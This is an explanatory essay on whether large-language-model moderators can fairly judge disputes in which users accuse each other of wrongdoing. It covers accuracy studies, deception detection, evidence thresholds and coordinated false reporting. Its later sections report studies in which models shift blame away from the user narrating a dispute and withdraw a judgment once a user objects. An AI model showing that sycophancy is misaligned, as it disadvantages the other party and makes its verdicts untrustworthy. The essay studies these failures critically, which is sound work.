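# Can language-model moderators fairly judge disputes in which users accuse each other of serious wrongdoing?

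## What a language-model moderator decides when users accuse each other

Content moderation means deciding which posts stay on a platform, which come down, and what happens to the accounts behind them. For most of the history of social media, paid reviewers, volunteers and fairly simple software shared this work. In the past few years, platforms have begun to give part of it to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A language-model moderator is a large language model that checks posts against a platform's written rules, then recommends an action or takes one. It can give its judgment in ordinary prose.

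Much of a moderator's job concerns spam, scams and nudity, where the post usually contains everything needed for a decision. When two users accuse each other of serious wrongdoing, however, the disputed facts lie outside the platform. In an invented thread from a neighbourhood group, user A writes that user B kept 4,000 dollars raised for a sick neighbour. B replies that A is a stalker who lies out of jealousy. The moderator then receives four reports against B. The two posts contain two alleged crimes (keeping the money and stalking) and one alleged motive (jealousy).

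### From rules and thread to an action

In an early example of a language-model moderator, *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) set up OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to moderate 95 subreddits, which are topic communities on Reddit, each with its own rules. Each prompt gave the community's name, description and numbered rules, followed by a single comment. The model had to return a yes or no on whether it would remove the comment, the text and number of any rule broken, a score from 1 to 5 for how bad the violation was, and an explanation.

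For B's reply, that prompt might return "yes", a rule against personal attacks, a score of 4, and a sentence noting that the comment calls another member a stalker and a liar. Software can then act on the "yes" by removing or hiding the post, locking the thread, or restricting or banning the account. A separate setting determines how high the model's confidence must be before the software acts. A person may check the result before the software acts, only after a complaint, or never.

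Large platforms rarely run the language model on every post. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which small, fast models scan most posts and the slower language model handles the ambiguous ones. The language model also labels examples to train other systems, audits past decisions, summarises long threads for human reviewers and drafts the explanations that users receive. So even when a person decides the dispute between A and B, that person may be working from a summary the model wrote.

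Older moderation tools are cruder than language models. A keyword filter removes any post that matches a list. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined the moderation logs of 24 subreddits and found that Reddit's AutoModerator had removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched a filter on transgender topics. In disputed cases where a bot acted first and a human acted last, the human had nearly always restored what the bot removed. A trained classifier does better than a keyword filter. It learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled, then scores each new post for a fixed category such as toxicity. If the policy changes, people may have to label new examples and retrain it.

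On the example thread, both tools would probably flag "stalker" and "lies" but miss A's sentence about the money, which contains no offensive words but is at least as grave an accusation. A language model can in principle detect that accusation, and it can follow a rule that the group's moderators rewrote that morning. Whether it does so depends on the input they give it. Kumar and colleagues gave their model one comment at a time, as did Alipour and colleagues in their own tests of language models. A model given only B's reply, without A's post above it, could mistake the reply for an unprovoked attack.

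### How far platforms have moved

The clearest case is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its enforcement in the next few years while it cut back on outside contractors. People would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were built on large language models. By June, AI of some kind was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Meta aimed to raise that share above 90 percent for certain formats by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90%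 of content moderation with AI* (2026).

Other companies are heading the same way, according to *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) by the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews some of Meta's decisions. The Board hopes language models will lead to fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users, but it worries about bias, invented facts, and trouble with sarcasm and coded language.

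Accounts of how well this is going conflict. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the systems miss nuance and take down posts they shouldn't, and that users find mistakes harder to fix than before. Meta answered that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages and could hide a poor record on disputes between users, which are presumably a small part of the total.

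The company's headline error rate has a similar problem. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted in a quarter. That could still be nearly 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items. Because the rate is a share of everything posted, B can't use it to work out how often a removal is a mistake.

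### Four questions in one thread

The moderator outputs a yes or a no with a sentence or two attached. Readers can easily mistake this for an answer to more than the model was asked. The example thread raises at least four questions.

Under its prompt, the model has to decide whether either post breaks a rule. B's use of "stalker" probably breaks a rule against personal attacks. If the group has a rule against naming private people, A's post may break it. Otherwise, A's post may not break any rule.

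The moderator has to decide who attacked whom. In the thread, A wrote first, and B's reply attacks A's character instead of disputing the claim about the money. But if B is right about the stalking, A's post is the latest step in an attack that began before the thread.

*Who is more to blame?* Members of the group could agree on every fact and still disagree about this. Some will think that accusing someone of theft in front of the neighbours is worse than an angry insult, while others will forgive the accusation if A believed it was true.

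*Is the accusation true?* The two accusations are independent, so B may have kept the money and A may also be stalking B. Bank records might settle the first accusation and messages or witnesses the second, but the two posts don't settle either.

Only the question about rules is enforcement in the narrow sense. The rest is adjudication, which means deciding who did what or who is to blame. In practice, the two are hard to separate. A moderator can't apply a rule against "false accusations" without first deciding what is false. And if the platform removes A's post for naming a private person, half the group will conclude that it has cleared B, even though it has decided nothing about the 4,000 dollars.

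Deciding whether a comment breaks a rule also doesn't always settle what the platform should do. In *Content Moderation by LLM*, the legal scholar Huang (2024) describes a case in which Facebook removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot", because "cowardly" attributed a negative character trait. The Oversight Board agreed that the comment broke the rule as written, but overturned the removal because it conflicted with Facebook's stated values and with human rights law. B's remark about jealousy is much the same kind of claim.

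### How well models answer the easiest of them

Nearly all the accuracy research concerns rule-breaking, and the early results were modest. Kumar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 500 comments that moderators had removed from each subreddit and 500 that they had left up. In the median community, the model agreed with the moderators 64 percent of the time. Moderators had removed 83 percent of the comments it chose to remove, but it caught only 40 percent of all the comments they had removed. On r/askscience, it agreed with the moderators less than half the time.

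*LLM-Mod* (2024) found the same imbalance with the same model on 744 posts. The model passed 92.3 percent of the acceptable posts but caught 43.1 percent of the violations, many of which the researchers had written themselves or generated with ChatGPT. It did well when a phrase such as "what if" revealed the violation, but badly when it had to infer the writer's stance. In one post, the writer described a friend's belief in running and then a personal preference for weights, in a forum that requires people to post their own views. The model mentioned the friend's perspective in its justification but still found no rule broken. This kind of mistake is worrying in disputes between users, where a moderator must keep track of who claimed what.

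Models have improved a great deal since GPT-3.5, including at applying general platform rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, which were given the social network Bluesky's policy, with Bluesky's own moderation system. The policy is about 3,000 words long, while Meta's is 26,000. Systems were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of violations a system catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model scored 0.60 and Bluesky's system 0.22. Human annotators had judged only 2.7 percent of those posts unsafe, so the comparison rests on about 27 violations. The best model caught two thirds of them, but nearly half of its flags were on posts that the annotators considered fine.

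Language models have a more mixed record on the rules of particular communities. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) summarize earlier studies as showing useful but uneven performance that varies with the rule and the community. They also tested two models that return a choice or a probability instead of prose. One generally got better at naming the broken rule when it also saw past decisions on similar posts, while the other improved less consistently.

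The results closest to the quarrel between A and B come from Alipour and colleagues, who separated out the cases on which moderators had disagreed. About one in seven moderation actions belonged to such a case. Trolling made up almost 10 percent of the disputed cases and 5 percent of the rest, and harassment was also overrepresented. Both offences often depend on what the writer meant, which the text may not reveal. The best model they tried, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, scored 0.61 on undisputed cases and about 0.51 on disputed ones, which is roughly what guessing would achieve on a set split evenly between approvals and removals. The sample leans towards political and argumentative communities, and stronger models have come out since, so the exact numbers may be out of date. But part of the difficulty is in the cases, because when experienced people who know the community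 can't agree, it isn't obvious which decision a better model should match.

All of these scores measure agreement with a human decision about a rule, not whether a model can tell if B took the money. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) comes closest, by testing whether models recognise that they lack the evidence to decide. Across 2,166 cases combining images and text, it found some of the largest failures at this step, along with a failure to revise the outcome once the missing context arrived. Prompting the models to reason did not reliably help. The cases involved visual content under platform policies, not accusations between users, so the result applies only by analogy. It is still worrying, because "I can't tell" is probably the correct answer to both allegations in the thread.

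### What would count as fair

"Fair" can mean several things here, and a system can pass on one and fail on another, so it helps to keep separate tests.

The moderator should make few errors against either party. Checking this requires counting wrongful sanctions on the accused separately from failures to act for an accuser who was right, since a good overall score can conceal a bad one for either group. The verdict on the same conduct should also not depend on who is speaking, which of A and B posted first, or whether A's friends filed reports. Both users should have a chance to answer before the platform takes serious action against them. Both should get reasons, which for B would include the rule, the offending words, and preferably a statement that the platform has made no finding about the money. They should also be able to appeal to someone who can change the result.

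The tests sometimes conflict. Hearing both sides takes time, and meanwhile the whole neighbourhood can read the accusation that B is a thief. If A really is a stalker, notifying A of exactly what B has reported may put B in danger.

Huang's framework is the most developed argument for giving the procedural tests priority. Huang argues that accuracy can be scored only when there is an agreed right answer. Easy cases have one, so in those a platform owes its users accuracy, speed and openness about how the system performs. A case is hard when the facts or context are complex, when the rule is vague, when several rules conflict, or when following the letter of a rule defeats its purpose. The example thread is hard because of its facts alone, and arguably also because a rule against personal attacks conflicts with the group's interest in warning members about missing money. Courts often fail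 to reach consensus in hard cases too. At least one justice dissented in 26 of 43 free-speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided over about twenty years. Huang argues that losers can accept a decision when it is properly justified and they had a real part in the process, so the goal in hard cases should be legitimacy, meaning power that people have reason to accept, rather than accuracy.

Huang therefore gives the language model a supporting role. It can use its own uncertainty to separate hard cases from easy ones, find context for human reviewers, draft explanations, and take users' objections in conversation. Experts should make the final decision when the case is important or the users remain dissatisfied.

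The argument has a gap when it is applied to accusations of crime. The Supreme Court's dissents are mostly about values, where there may be no fact for the judges to get wrong. But B either kept the 4,000 dollars or didn't, and the moderator doesn't know which. If B is innocent, a ruling that B is a thief is unjust, even if it is carefully reasoned and both users participated fully. Because accuracy still matters in a case like this, the moderator should limit what it claims to have decided.

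The conversational role also has a weakness. In *LLM-Mod*, the model flagged a joke as discriminatory. When the researchers, playing a human moderator, told it the joke was harmless, it agreed and withdrew its judgment. A moderator that yields so readily would favor whichever of A and B argued longer. Huang acknowledges that models tend to please users and that a wrong explanation can still convince people.

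The opposing view is that consistency and speed are themselves a large part of fairness. Meta said in its announcement that AI helps it apply human judgment "more consistently across billions of pieces of content". Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* includes Dave Willner's argument that models can also explain policies and decisions to users, which few platforms could afford to have people do.

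The argument is stronger than it may sound. If human moderators contradict each other in one case out of seven, the outcome for B depends partly on who is on duty. A careful expert ruling does little for B if it arrives after the neighbours have made up their minds. Humans are also not always right when they disagree with a model. For *Building an LLM-Powered Content Moderation Bot in the Classroom*, Grossman, Mensah and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 students who had built language-model moderators for the chat service Discord. When a student and the model disagreed, a closer look often favoured the model.

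Huang's practical objection that language models are too slow and expensive for routine use, for which he cited a few seconds per post, has also weakened. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian article, *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту*, that in October 2026 the company Musubi released a small model that applies a policy written in plain English in under 50 milliseconds. The model returns only a yes or no, so the user gets a faster decision but no reasons.

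It is less clear how consistent the models are. Majumdar and colleagues found that 95 to 96 percent of a model's decisions stayed the same when they varied how much of the policy it received, but many of the posts were plainly harmless, so there was little reason for those decisions to change. Two different models also agreed on most posts, but one often considered safe what the other labelled rude, and B's reply is that kind of post. Decisions can also change when a model is updated. Kumar and colleagues ran the same prompts on the same comments with the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5, and the share of violations caught fell from 63 to 40 percent. The same post could therefore have been judged differently in March and July, even if the rules had not changed.

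Even a perfectly consistent moderator would treat A and B alike only on the question it can answer. That is enough to justify some quick, reversible steps, such as locking the thread or hiding both posts while someone investigates, but not a ban that depends on the theft or the stalking having happened.

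## What a thread can prove: evidence, reports and the threshold for action

To justify banning B for theft, the moderator would need evidence that B took the money. The thread contains A's accusation, B's denial and four reports, and all of them are weaker evidence than they look.

### What the posts leave out

The likelihood ratio is one way to measure the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the accusation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the accusation is false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains, a ratio above 1 supports the accusation, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

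Much of the evidence in the thread has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Everyone may agree that B collected 4,000 dollars, but B would have collected it whether B kept it or handed it all over. B's anger doesn't help either, because an exposed thief and an innocent person falsely accused by a neighbour might both attack the accuser.

Missing evidence can outweigh everything the moderator has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fenton and Neil's reconstruction of the case against Sally Clark, a British mother accused of murdering her two baby sons. In their reconstruction, bruises on the boys and the lack of any sign of disease raised the probability of guilt from 0.08 to 0.70. New evidence at the appeal that one of the boys had been ill then lowered it to less than 0.005. A receipt showing that B had paid the sick neighbour's rent could likewise make A's accusation much less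 likely to be true, but the moderator could not tell from the thread that the receipt existed.

Users can post evidence, but a moderator often can't check it. *Investigating Moderation Challenges to Combating Hate and Harassment* (Tabassum, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 discussions from two forums where Reddit's volunteer moderators ask for help. Reddit did not accept images as evidence in reports, because users can edit them, but users can also edit or delete their posts. One moderator described a user who left abusive posts up for three days, until everyone had seen them, and then deleted them. Another moderator described removing an offensive image, after which its poster wrote angry comments, then edited them to sound reasonable before other moderators arrived.

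A missing reply can also mislead. Some users posted an insult and then blocked the target, who could no longer see or answer the comment and so appeared to have no answer. These forums attract the hardest cases, and the discussions end in 2022, so they show that such tactics exist but not how common they are. A platform could counter some of these tactics by saving a copy of the thread when the first report arrives. However, some moderators opposed keeping edit histories because other users could search them for personal information.

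The accusation of jealousy is even harder to prove, because nobody can observe a motive. It also matters less than it seems to, because a jealous neighbour can still be right about the money.

### Can a reader tell who is lying?

People are poor at telling whether someone is lying, so the wording of a thread may not settle a dispute when the facts are missing. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged, without training or special aids, whether someone was lying. They were right 54 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. They leaned towards belief, recognising 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies. Hearing the speaker may not help, since accuracy did not differ significantly between written transcripts, audio and video with sound.

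People judged 47 percent of lies and 39 percent of truths to be lies, which gives a likelihood ratio of 47/39, or about 1.2. So a moderator who was undecided about A's honesty and then felt that A was lying should raise the probability that A is lying from 50 percent to about 55.

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of programs that try to detect lies from text. The programs averaged 74.4 percent accuracy on an even mix of truths and lies. Large language models were about one percentage point less accurate than simpler statistical methods, but the literature search ended in March 2025 and so missed the newest models.

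The 74 percent is probably too high for a real dispute. Only about one report in eight used statements that researchers could fully verify. Accuracy dropped by almost five points when a program was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, and in some earlier studies it fell to chance on a new kind of lie. The most reused datasets paired genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor with fake ones by paid online workers. A program could do well on those by recognising where a review came from rather than any sign of lying.

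Even if the figure held, it would be dangerous to act on. Suppose that one accuser in ten is lying and that a program is 74 percent accurate on both liars and honest people. Among 1,000 accusers, it would flag 74 of the 100 liars, but also about 230 of the 900 honest people. About three in four of the people flagged would be telling the truth.

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tried to remove the shortcuts. They asked people to argue for a claim, and counted the argument as deceptive if the writer didn't believe the claim. Models that had done well on older datasets performed near chance on these arguments. Language models, including larger ones, labelled most of the arguments truthful. When prompted to reason step by step, they tended to label arguments deceptive instead. The models' explanations suggest that they took correct facts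 and personal opinions as signs of honesty. A's post might benefit from that, because the collection and the sick neighbour are both real.

A false accuser would probably mix lies with truth. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) tested how well models detect lies in mostly true accounts. The best model, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with extra training on the task, reached 64 percent.

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) reports the test closest to how a language-model moderator works. Four models judged 700 statements, about half of them lies, taken from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court transcripts and interviews with students who denied cheating. Each prompt set out the principles of one of seven theories of deception, and in half the runs the model also received passages from that theory's literature. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right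 54.6 percent of the time, almost exactly matching human accuracy. The extra passages made no difference to accuracy.

The choice of theory did change how suspicious the models were. They called 32 percent of the statements true when using a theory that honest people offer details others can check, and 88 percent true when using a theory that most communication is honest. Accuracy stayed between 51 and 59 percent across all seven theories. So whoever writes the prompt can make a moderator more trusting or suspicious without making it much better at spotting lies. Two platforms could run the same model on A's post with different prompts and reach opposite verdicts, each with a fluent explanation.

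Stronger models than these four may do somewhat better, but they would still have only the two posts to work from. Even a perfect lie detector would not settle the dispute, because A could sincerely believe that B kept the money and be wrong. Velutharambath and colleagues insist on distinguishing whether a writer believes a claim from whether the claim is true.

### When the backstory changes

Readers also judge a message by what they think happened before it. For *Words Like Knives*, Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write 5,772 conversations between friends, relatives and romantic partners. The model also wrote two backstories for each conversation, one that made a particular character's behaviour understandable and one that made it look worse. In their example, a mother tells her daughter, "You should spend more time at home with me." The remark comes across as grief with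 one backstory and as an attempt at control with the other.

The researchers then had 91 people rate 120 of these conversations. Each person saw only positive or only negative backstories, but the conversations were the same in both groups. People who read the negative backstories judged the character a worse communicator, assumed worse intentions and felt less sympathy. The first two differences were moderate, at 0.55 and 0.65 standard deviations, and the difference in sympathy was large, at 0.92. Ratings of single messages differed less, by 0.23.

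Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 1.5 Pro) rated the same messages, and the researchers compared each rating with those of people who had read the same backstory. The models generally did better with the whole conversation than with a single message. Adding a positive backstory to the conversation did not significantly improve their performance. Adding a negative one helped GPT-4o slightly, but Llama's F1 score fell from 0.53 to 0.37 and Gemini's from 0.45 to 0.37. Llama and Gemini both judged the messages more harshly than people did.

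I would not read much into the exact scores, because the conversations were artificial and the models are now old. The human raters also agreed with each other only moderately, which limits how well any model could match them. The human result is still a problem for a moderator. Participants in the experiment could take the backstory as fact, but in the neighbourhood group it comes from A or B, and each has a reason to make the other look bad. If the moderator has only A's history, it may misread B's reply in A's favour. It can ask both users for their history, but their answers will also be claims.

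### How much doubt to accept

A platform can't be certain, so it has to decide how much doubt to accept before it acts. Let p be the probability that B took the money. C1 is the harm from sanctioning B if B is innocent, and C2 is the harm from not sanctioning B if B is guilty.

A sanction is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Sparing B is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C2. The sanction is the better choice when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2, and rearranging that gives the rule:

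p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If banning an innocent person is nine times as bad as sparing a guilty one, the threshold is 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars who favour this approach interpret the courts' ordinary civil standard as a probability above 0.5, and some interpret "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability above 0.95.

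If the platform bans users at a threshold of 0.9 and its probabilities are sound, it should expect at most 10 percent of its bans to be mistaken, while up to 90 percent of its decisions to spare someone could be. The actual numbers depend on which cases come in and how strong the evidence is, so the threshold doesn't mean that the platform will spare nine guilty users for every innocent one it bans.

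The rule also depends on a reliable probability, and a language model may not be right nine times out of ten when its confidence score is 90 percent. To check, the platform would have to compare past confidence scores with what really happened, which it rarely finds out.

Some legal scholars object that no probability is enough by itself. Suppose 95 percent of accusations about stolen donations turned out to be true. A platform with a threshold of 0.9 could then ban B without looking at anything B did. Most people would find that unfair, even though the arithmetic is correct. The encyclopedia describes one view on which the evidence must also survive scrutiny of the individual case. A moderator applying that view would not ban B without some evidence about B in particular.

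### Four reports, or one report four times

Suppose the moderator initially considers B's guilt and innocence equally likely, and each report is twice as likely to arrive if B is guilty as if B is innocent. That is a likelihood ratio of 2, so each report doubles the odds of guilt. Four reports raise the odds from 1 to 1 to 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or 0.94. That is enough for a ban at the 0.9 threshold, while three reports would give only 0.89.

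Multiplying the ratios like this works only if the reports are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the mistake of assuming independence with two security cameras that point at the same spot. If one records somebody who looks like the defendant, the other almost certainly will too, whether or not it is the defendant, so the second recording adds almost no evidence.

Now suppose that the four reporters are friends of A, who asked them in a group chat to report B. Once one of them had reported B, the other three were going to do the same, so the four reports count as one. The odds are then 2 to 1, and the probability is 0.67. If the friends would have reported B regardless of what happened to the money, their reports are no evidence and the probability stays at 0.5.

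Organised false reporting exploits a moderator that counts reports without checking where they came from. Ten coordinated friends could push the odds to 1,024 to 1, a probability above 0.999, even if none of them knew anything about the money. Reports made in good faith can also mislead such a moderator. Four neighbours who report B because they believe A's post know only what A told them.

The result also depends on the probability the moderator starts with. If it thinks only one such accusation in ten is true, the odds start at 1 to 9, and four independent reports raise the probability to only 0.64.

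The moderators in Tabassum and colleagues' study had seen people use false reports to attack others. One complained that any user, even one moderators had banned for harassment, could use false reports to get someone suspended from the whole site. In another community, a moderator lost their account after reporting abuse of the report button. A few people can also appear to be many. One team traced persistent downvoting across its forum to two or three former members, and other moderators described banned users who returned with new accounts.

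Reddit hides reporters' identities from its volunteer moderators. This protects people who report honestly and makes it harder for moderators to suppress complaints. But a volunteer with four reports against B can't tell whether they came from four strangers or from A's friends. A language model with the same information would have the same problem.

The platform has more information than the moderator. It could check whether the accounts are new, whether they have reported people together before, and whether all four reports arrived within minutes of each other. It could then give the moderator an estimate of the number of independent sources, without naming anyone. Many of the moderators wanted some way to hold false reporters accountable without exposing honest ones.

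The reporting form could also include a field for what each person knows first-hand. Someone who writes "B is a thief" is only repeating A's post, but "I gave B 50 dollars and the family never received it" is new evidence if it is true.

### A different threshold for each action

A probability of 0.67 is too low for the ban, but it may be enough for a milder penalty. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) gives a version of the threshold rule in which the required probability rises with the severity of the undeserved punishment, s, and equals s / (s + 1). In Günther's illustration, a 30-year sentence for murder has a severity of 10 and therefore needs a probability of about 0.91.

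Günther's thresholds never fall below one half because Günther considers only whether the accused deserves the punishment, and deliberately leaves out the benefit of stopping someone dangerous. A platform has to consider that benefit, since protecting users is much of the reason it moderates. If B is about to start another collection, waiting could do the neighbours a lot of harm, while a short delay would do an innocent B fairly little. A temporary restriction could then make sense even if B is probably innocent.

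Here is how the rule might apply to B. The cost ratios are invented, and another platform could reasonably choose different ones.

| Action | Cost of wrongly acting, compared with wrongly holding back | Threshold | Justified at 0.67? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the thread for two days | 1 to 4 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Pause B's new collections for a month | 1 to 2 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Hide both posts during a review | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | Yes |
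| Suspend B's account for a month | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | No |
| Ban B permanently | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | No |

If the platform used a single threshold for all five actions, it would either ban people on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence before locking a thread.

A needs the same protection. If the platform also applies a ratio of 9 to 1 before banning someone for a false accusation, it can ban A only when the probability that B took the money is below 0.1, and even then A may have made an honest mistake. Between 0.1 and 0.9, it can ban neither of them over the missing 4,000 dollars. That range probably covers most disputes of this kind, so a moderator needs to be able to answer that the evidence doesn't allow a verdict.

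The stalking needs its own probability. Four reports about missing money have no bearing on whether A follows B home.

### Written rules on unproven accusations

Published rules vary considerably, and Wikipedia has one of the strictest. Under its policy on biographies of living people, anyone accused of a crime is presumed innocent until a court convicts them. If the person isn't a public figure, editors must seriously consider leaving the accusation out unless there has been a conviction. Editors can therefore rely on a court instead of estimating whether the person did it.

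An encyclopedia can wait for a verdict, but a neighbourhood group may want to warn its members before the next collection. Most disputes over 4,000 dollars probably never reach a criminal court anyway. Applying Wikipedia's rule to the group would protect an innocent B very well, but it would also prevent an honest A from warning anyone.

Reddit's site-wide rule on personal information, as Tabassum and colleagues quote it, tells users to "respect the privacy of others" and bans revealing confidential information to instigate harassment. It does not address whether an accusation is true. The moderators found it hard to apply. One asked whether they had to delete a user's bad review of a doctor after someone claiming to be the doctor's lawyer threatened to sue. Others wanted clearer definitions, though some moderators warned that hostile users would follow a precise rule to the letter while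 defeating its purpose.

Facebook removed the "cowardly bot" comment under its rule against attributing negative character traits, and that rule depends on how an insult is worded. A moderator could apply a similar rule to B's "liar", but probably not to A's calmly worded accusation.

A moderator can apply rules about wording and privacy from the thread alone, which is an advantage. But those rules don't settle what the moderator should do when a user politely makes a serious accusation that may be true. For such cases, a platform would need to state what evidence it requires before each action and what happens to the accusation in the meantime.

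### What a high threshold costs victims

A threshold of 0.9 protects the accused but fails victims who can't prove what happened to them. Theft from a collection leaves bank records, but threats and sexual coercion often happen in private, and the victim may have only their own account as evidence. The wording of that account barely changes the probability that it is true. A platform that requires 0.9 before it does anything would turn away nearly all such victims along with the false accusers, and people who expect to be turned away may stop reporting.

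One moderator studied by Tabassum and colleagues, who ran a mental health forum, had reported a user for encouraging members to harm themselves and was still waiting for a reply from Reddit's staff 72 hours later. Moderators in the study felt that victims without other support often had to choose between leaving the community and enduring the harassment.

A platform can protect people without deciding who is guilty. It can stop the accuser and the accused from contacting each other or viewing each other's profiles. It can also lock the thread, save a copy, and, if the accused is collecting money, hold the next collection until someone has seen receipts. If the accusation turns out to be false, the platform can undo these measures, and the accused will have lost much less than they would have from a ban.

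Reversible measures still do some harm. Hiding A's post silences A, who may be telling the truth. The moderator could instead let A repost what A knows first-hand, such as how much A gave and what the family said about it, without calling B a thief. Locking the thread straight after A's post would leave the accusation visible and B unable to answer, so the moderator should let B reply first.

Low thresholds are also easy to abuse. If the moderator in the table started from even odds, it could lock the thread and pause B's collections before any report arrived, which is a good reason not to assume even odds for every accusation. A's friends could keep B restricted for months by reporting B again each time the restrictions ended. To prevent that, the platform could let restrictions lapse after a fixed period and renew them only for new evidence, such as a bank record or a first-hand witness.

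## Bias toward whoever tells the story

A language-model moderator has a narrator bias if its verdict on a dispute changes only because the narrator, the party whose first-person account it reads, has changed. For example, in a quarrel between A and B, the moderator may read the thread itself, with both usernames attached. It may instead read a complaint narrated by A, who writes, "I asked where the money went and B called me a stalker," or an appeal narrated by B, who writes, "I was defending myself against a lie."

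Researchers often treat this bias as a kind of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or favour its user, but the two overlap only partly. Overpraising a user's holiday plans can be harmless, but favouring one side in a dispute always disadvantages the other. A model can also favour one speaker in a transcript when neither speaker is its user.

### Changing one name to "Me"

The cleanest test comes from Farzi, Dietz and Carton (2026), in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*. They took arguments between Wikipedia editors in which crowdworkers had marked the personal attacks, and kept only those with a single attack, in the last comment, so that each argument had one known attacker. They then replaced one editor's username with "Me" and changed nothing else.

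Each argument had a neutral version with all the usernames and a version for each speaker, including the attacker, with that speaker as "Me". The researchers ran every version twice, once with the final attack visible and once with it removed. They asked the models separately whether the conversation ended in a personal attack, who made the attack, and whose behaviour was more problematic. For the last two questions, the models picked from a list of the speakers.

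Every argument contained an attack, so the detection score is how often the model answered yes. The identification score is how often it named the attacker. Blame has no official right answer, because an editor who loses their temper may have been provoked. The researchers therefore measured whether the model blamed the attacker more or less often when only a name changed. An impartial judge should give the same answer each time, whoever deserved the blame.

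When the attack was visible, detection barely changed, going from 75.8 percent in the neutral version to 75.0 percent when the attacker was "Me". Identification fell from 78.5 to 72.0 percent, and blame on the attacker fell from 66.7 to 58.5 percent. When somebody else was "Me", blame on the attacker rose to 70.5 percent. Farzi and colleagues call the gap in blame between the two "Me" versions the perspective range, which was 12 percentage points here. With the attack removed, it widened to 16.5 points, as the attacker got the blame 54.8 percent of the time when someone else narrated and 38.3 percent when the attacker did. Picking a speaker at random would have blamed the attacker 36.1 percent of the time.

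The models noticed the attack about as often as before but held the narrator responsible for it less often. Even when a model had answered that there was an attack, blame on the attacker fell from 67.7 to 57.7 percent. This is a problem for platforms because most tests of moderation models check only whether the model can tell if a comment breaks a rule, and such a test would have found almost nothing wrong here.

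The study's averages are a better guide to the size of the bias than its most striking number, the corruption rate, which is the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong once the attacker was "Me". For blame, the corruption rate was 26.8 percent with the attack visible and 40.6 percent with it hidden. When the attack was hidden, a "correct" verdict meant blaming the person who went on to make an attack the model couldn't see. The models' answers also vary from run to run. On the detection question with the attack hidden, the corruption rate was 17.1 percent even though the average hardly moved, so a good part of the 40.6 percent is probably noise.

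### Some models barely do it

Those averages come from four models that behaved quite differently. The table gives the percentage of each model's verdicts that blamed the attacker when the attack was visible. The last column shows how often the model blamed "Me" when someone else had made the attack.

| Model | All usernames | Attacker is "Me" | Someone else is "Me" | "Me" wrongly blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
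| GPT-4.1 mini | 77.9 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.9 | 56.8 | 61.8 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.4 | 45.2 | 73.6 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.4 | 42.8 | 72.9 | 9.9 |

Llama and Qwen account for most of the effect. GPT-4.1 mini lost only about two points, which could be chance. Mistral's shift was small, but it wrongly blamed the narrator about a fifth of the time and wasn't very accurate in any version. Llama almost never wrongly blamed the narrator, but mainly because it rarely blamed the narrator for anything.

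In the third column, Llama and Qwen seem to become more accurate when an innocent speaker narrates. Farzi and colleagues checked this on the identification question by comparing results by number of speakers. Having the innocent party as "Me" raised accuracy by 13.1 points in two-person arguments but did not raise it in six-person ones. When there are only two speakers and the innocent one is "Me", a model that avoids blaming "Me" can only blame the attacker. A dispute between A and B has the same structure. A platform that tested a biased moderator on complaints from genuine victims would therefore find it very accurate, and would discover the bias only when an aggressor complained first.

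The study has limits. Three of the four models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all four are well behind current ones. All the arguments were in English and taken from Wikipedia, and the attack always came last.

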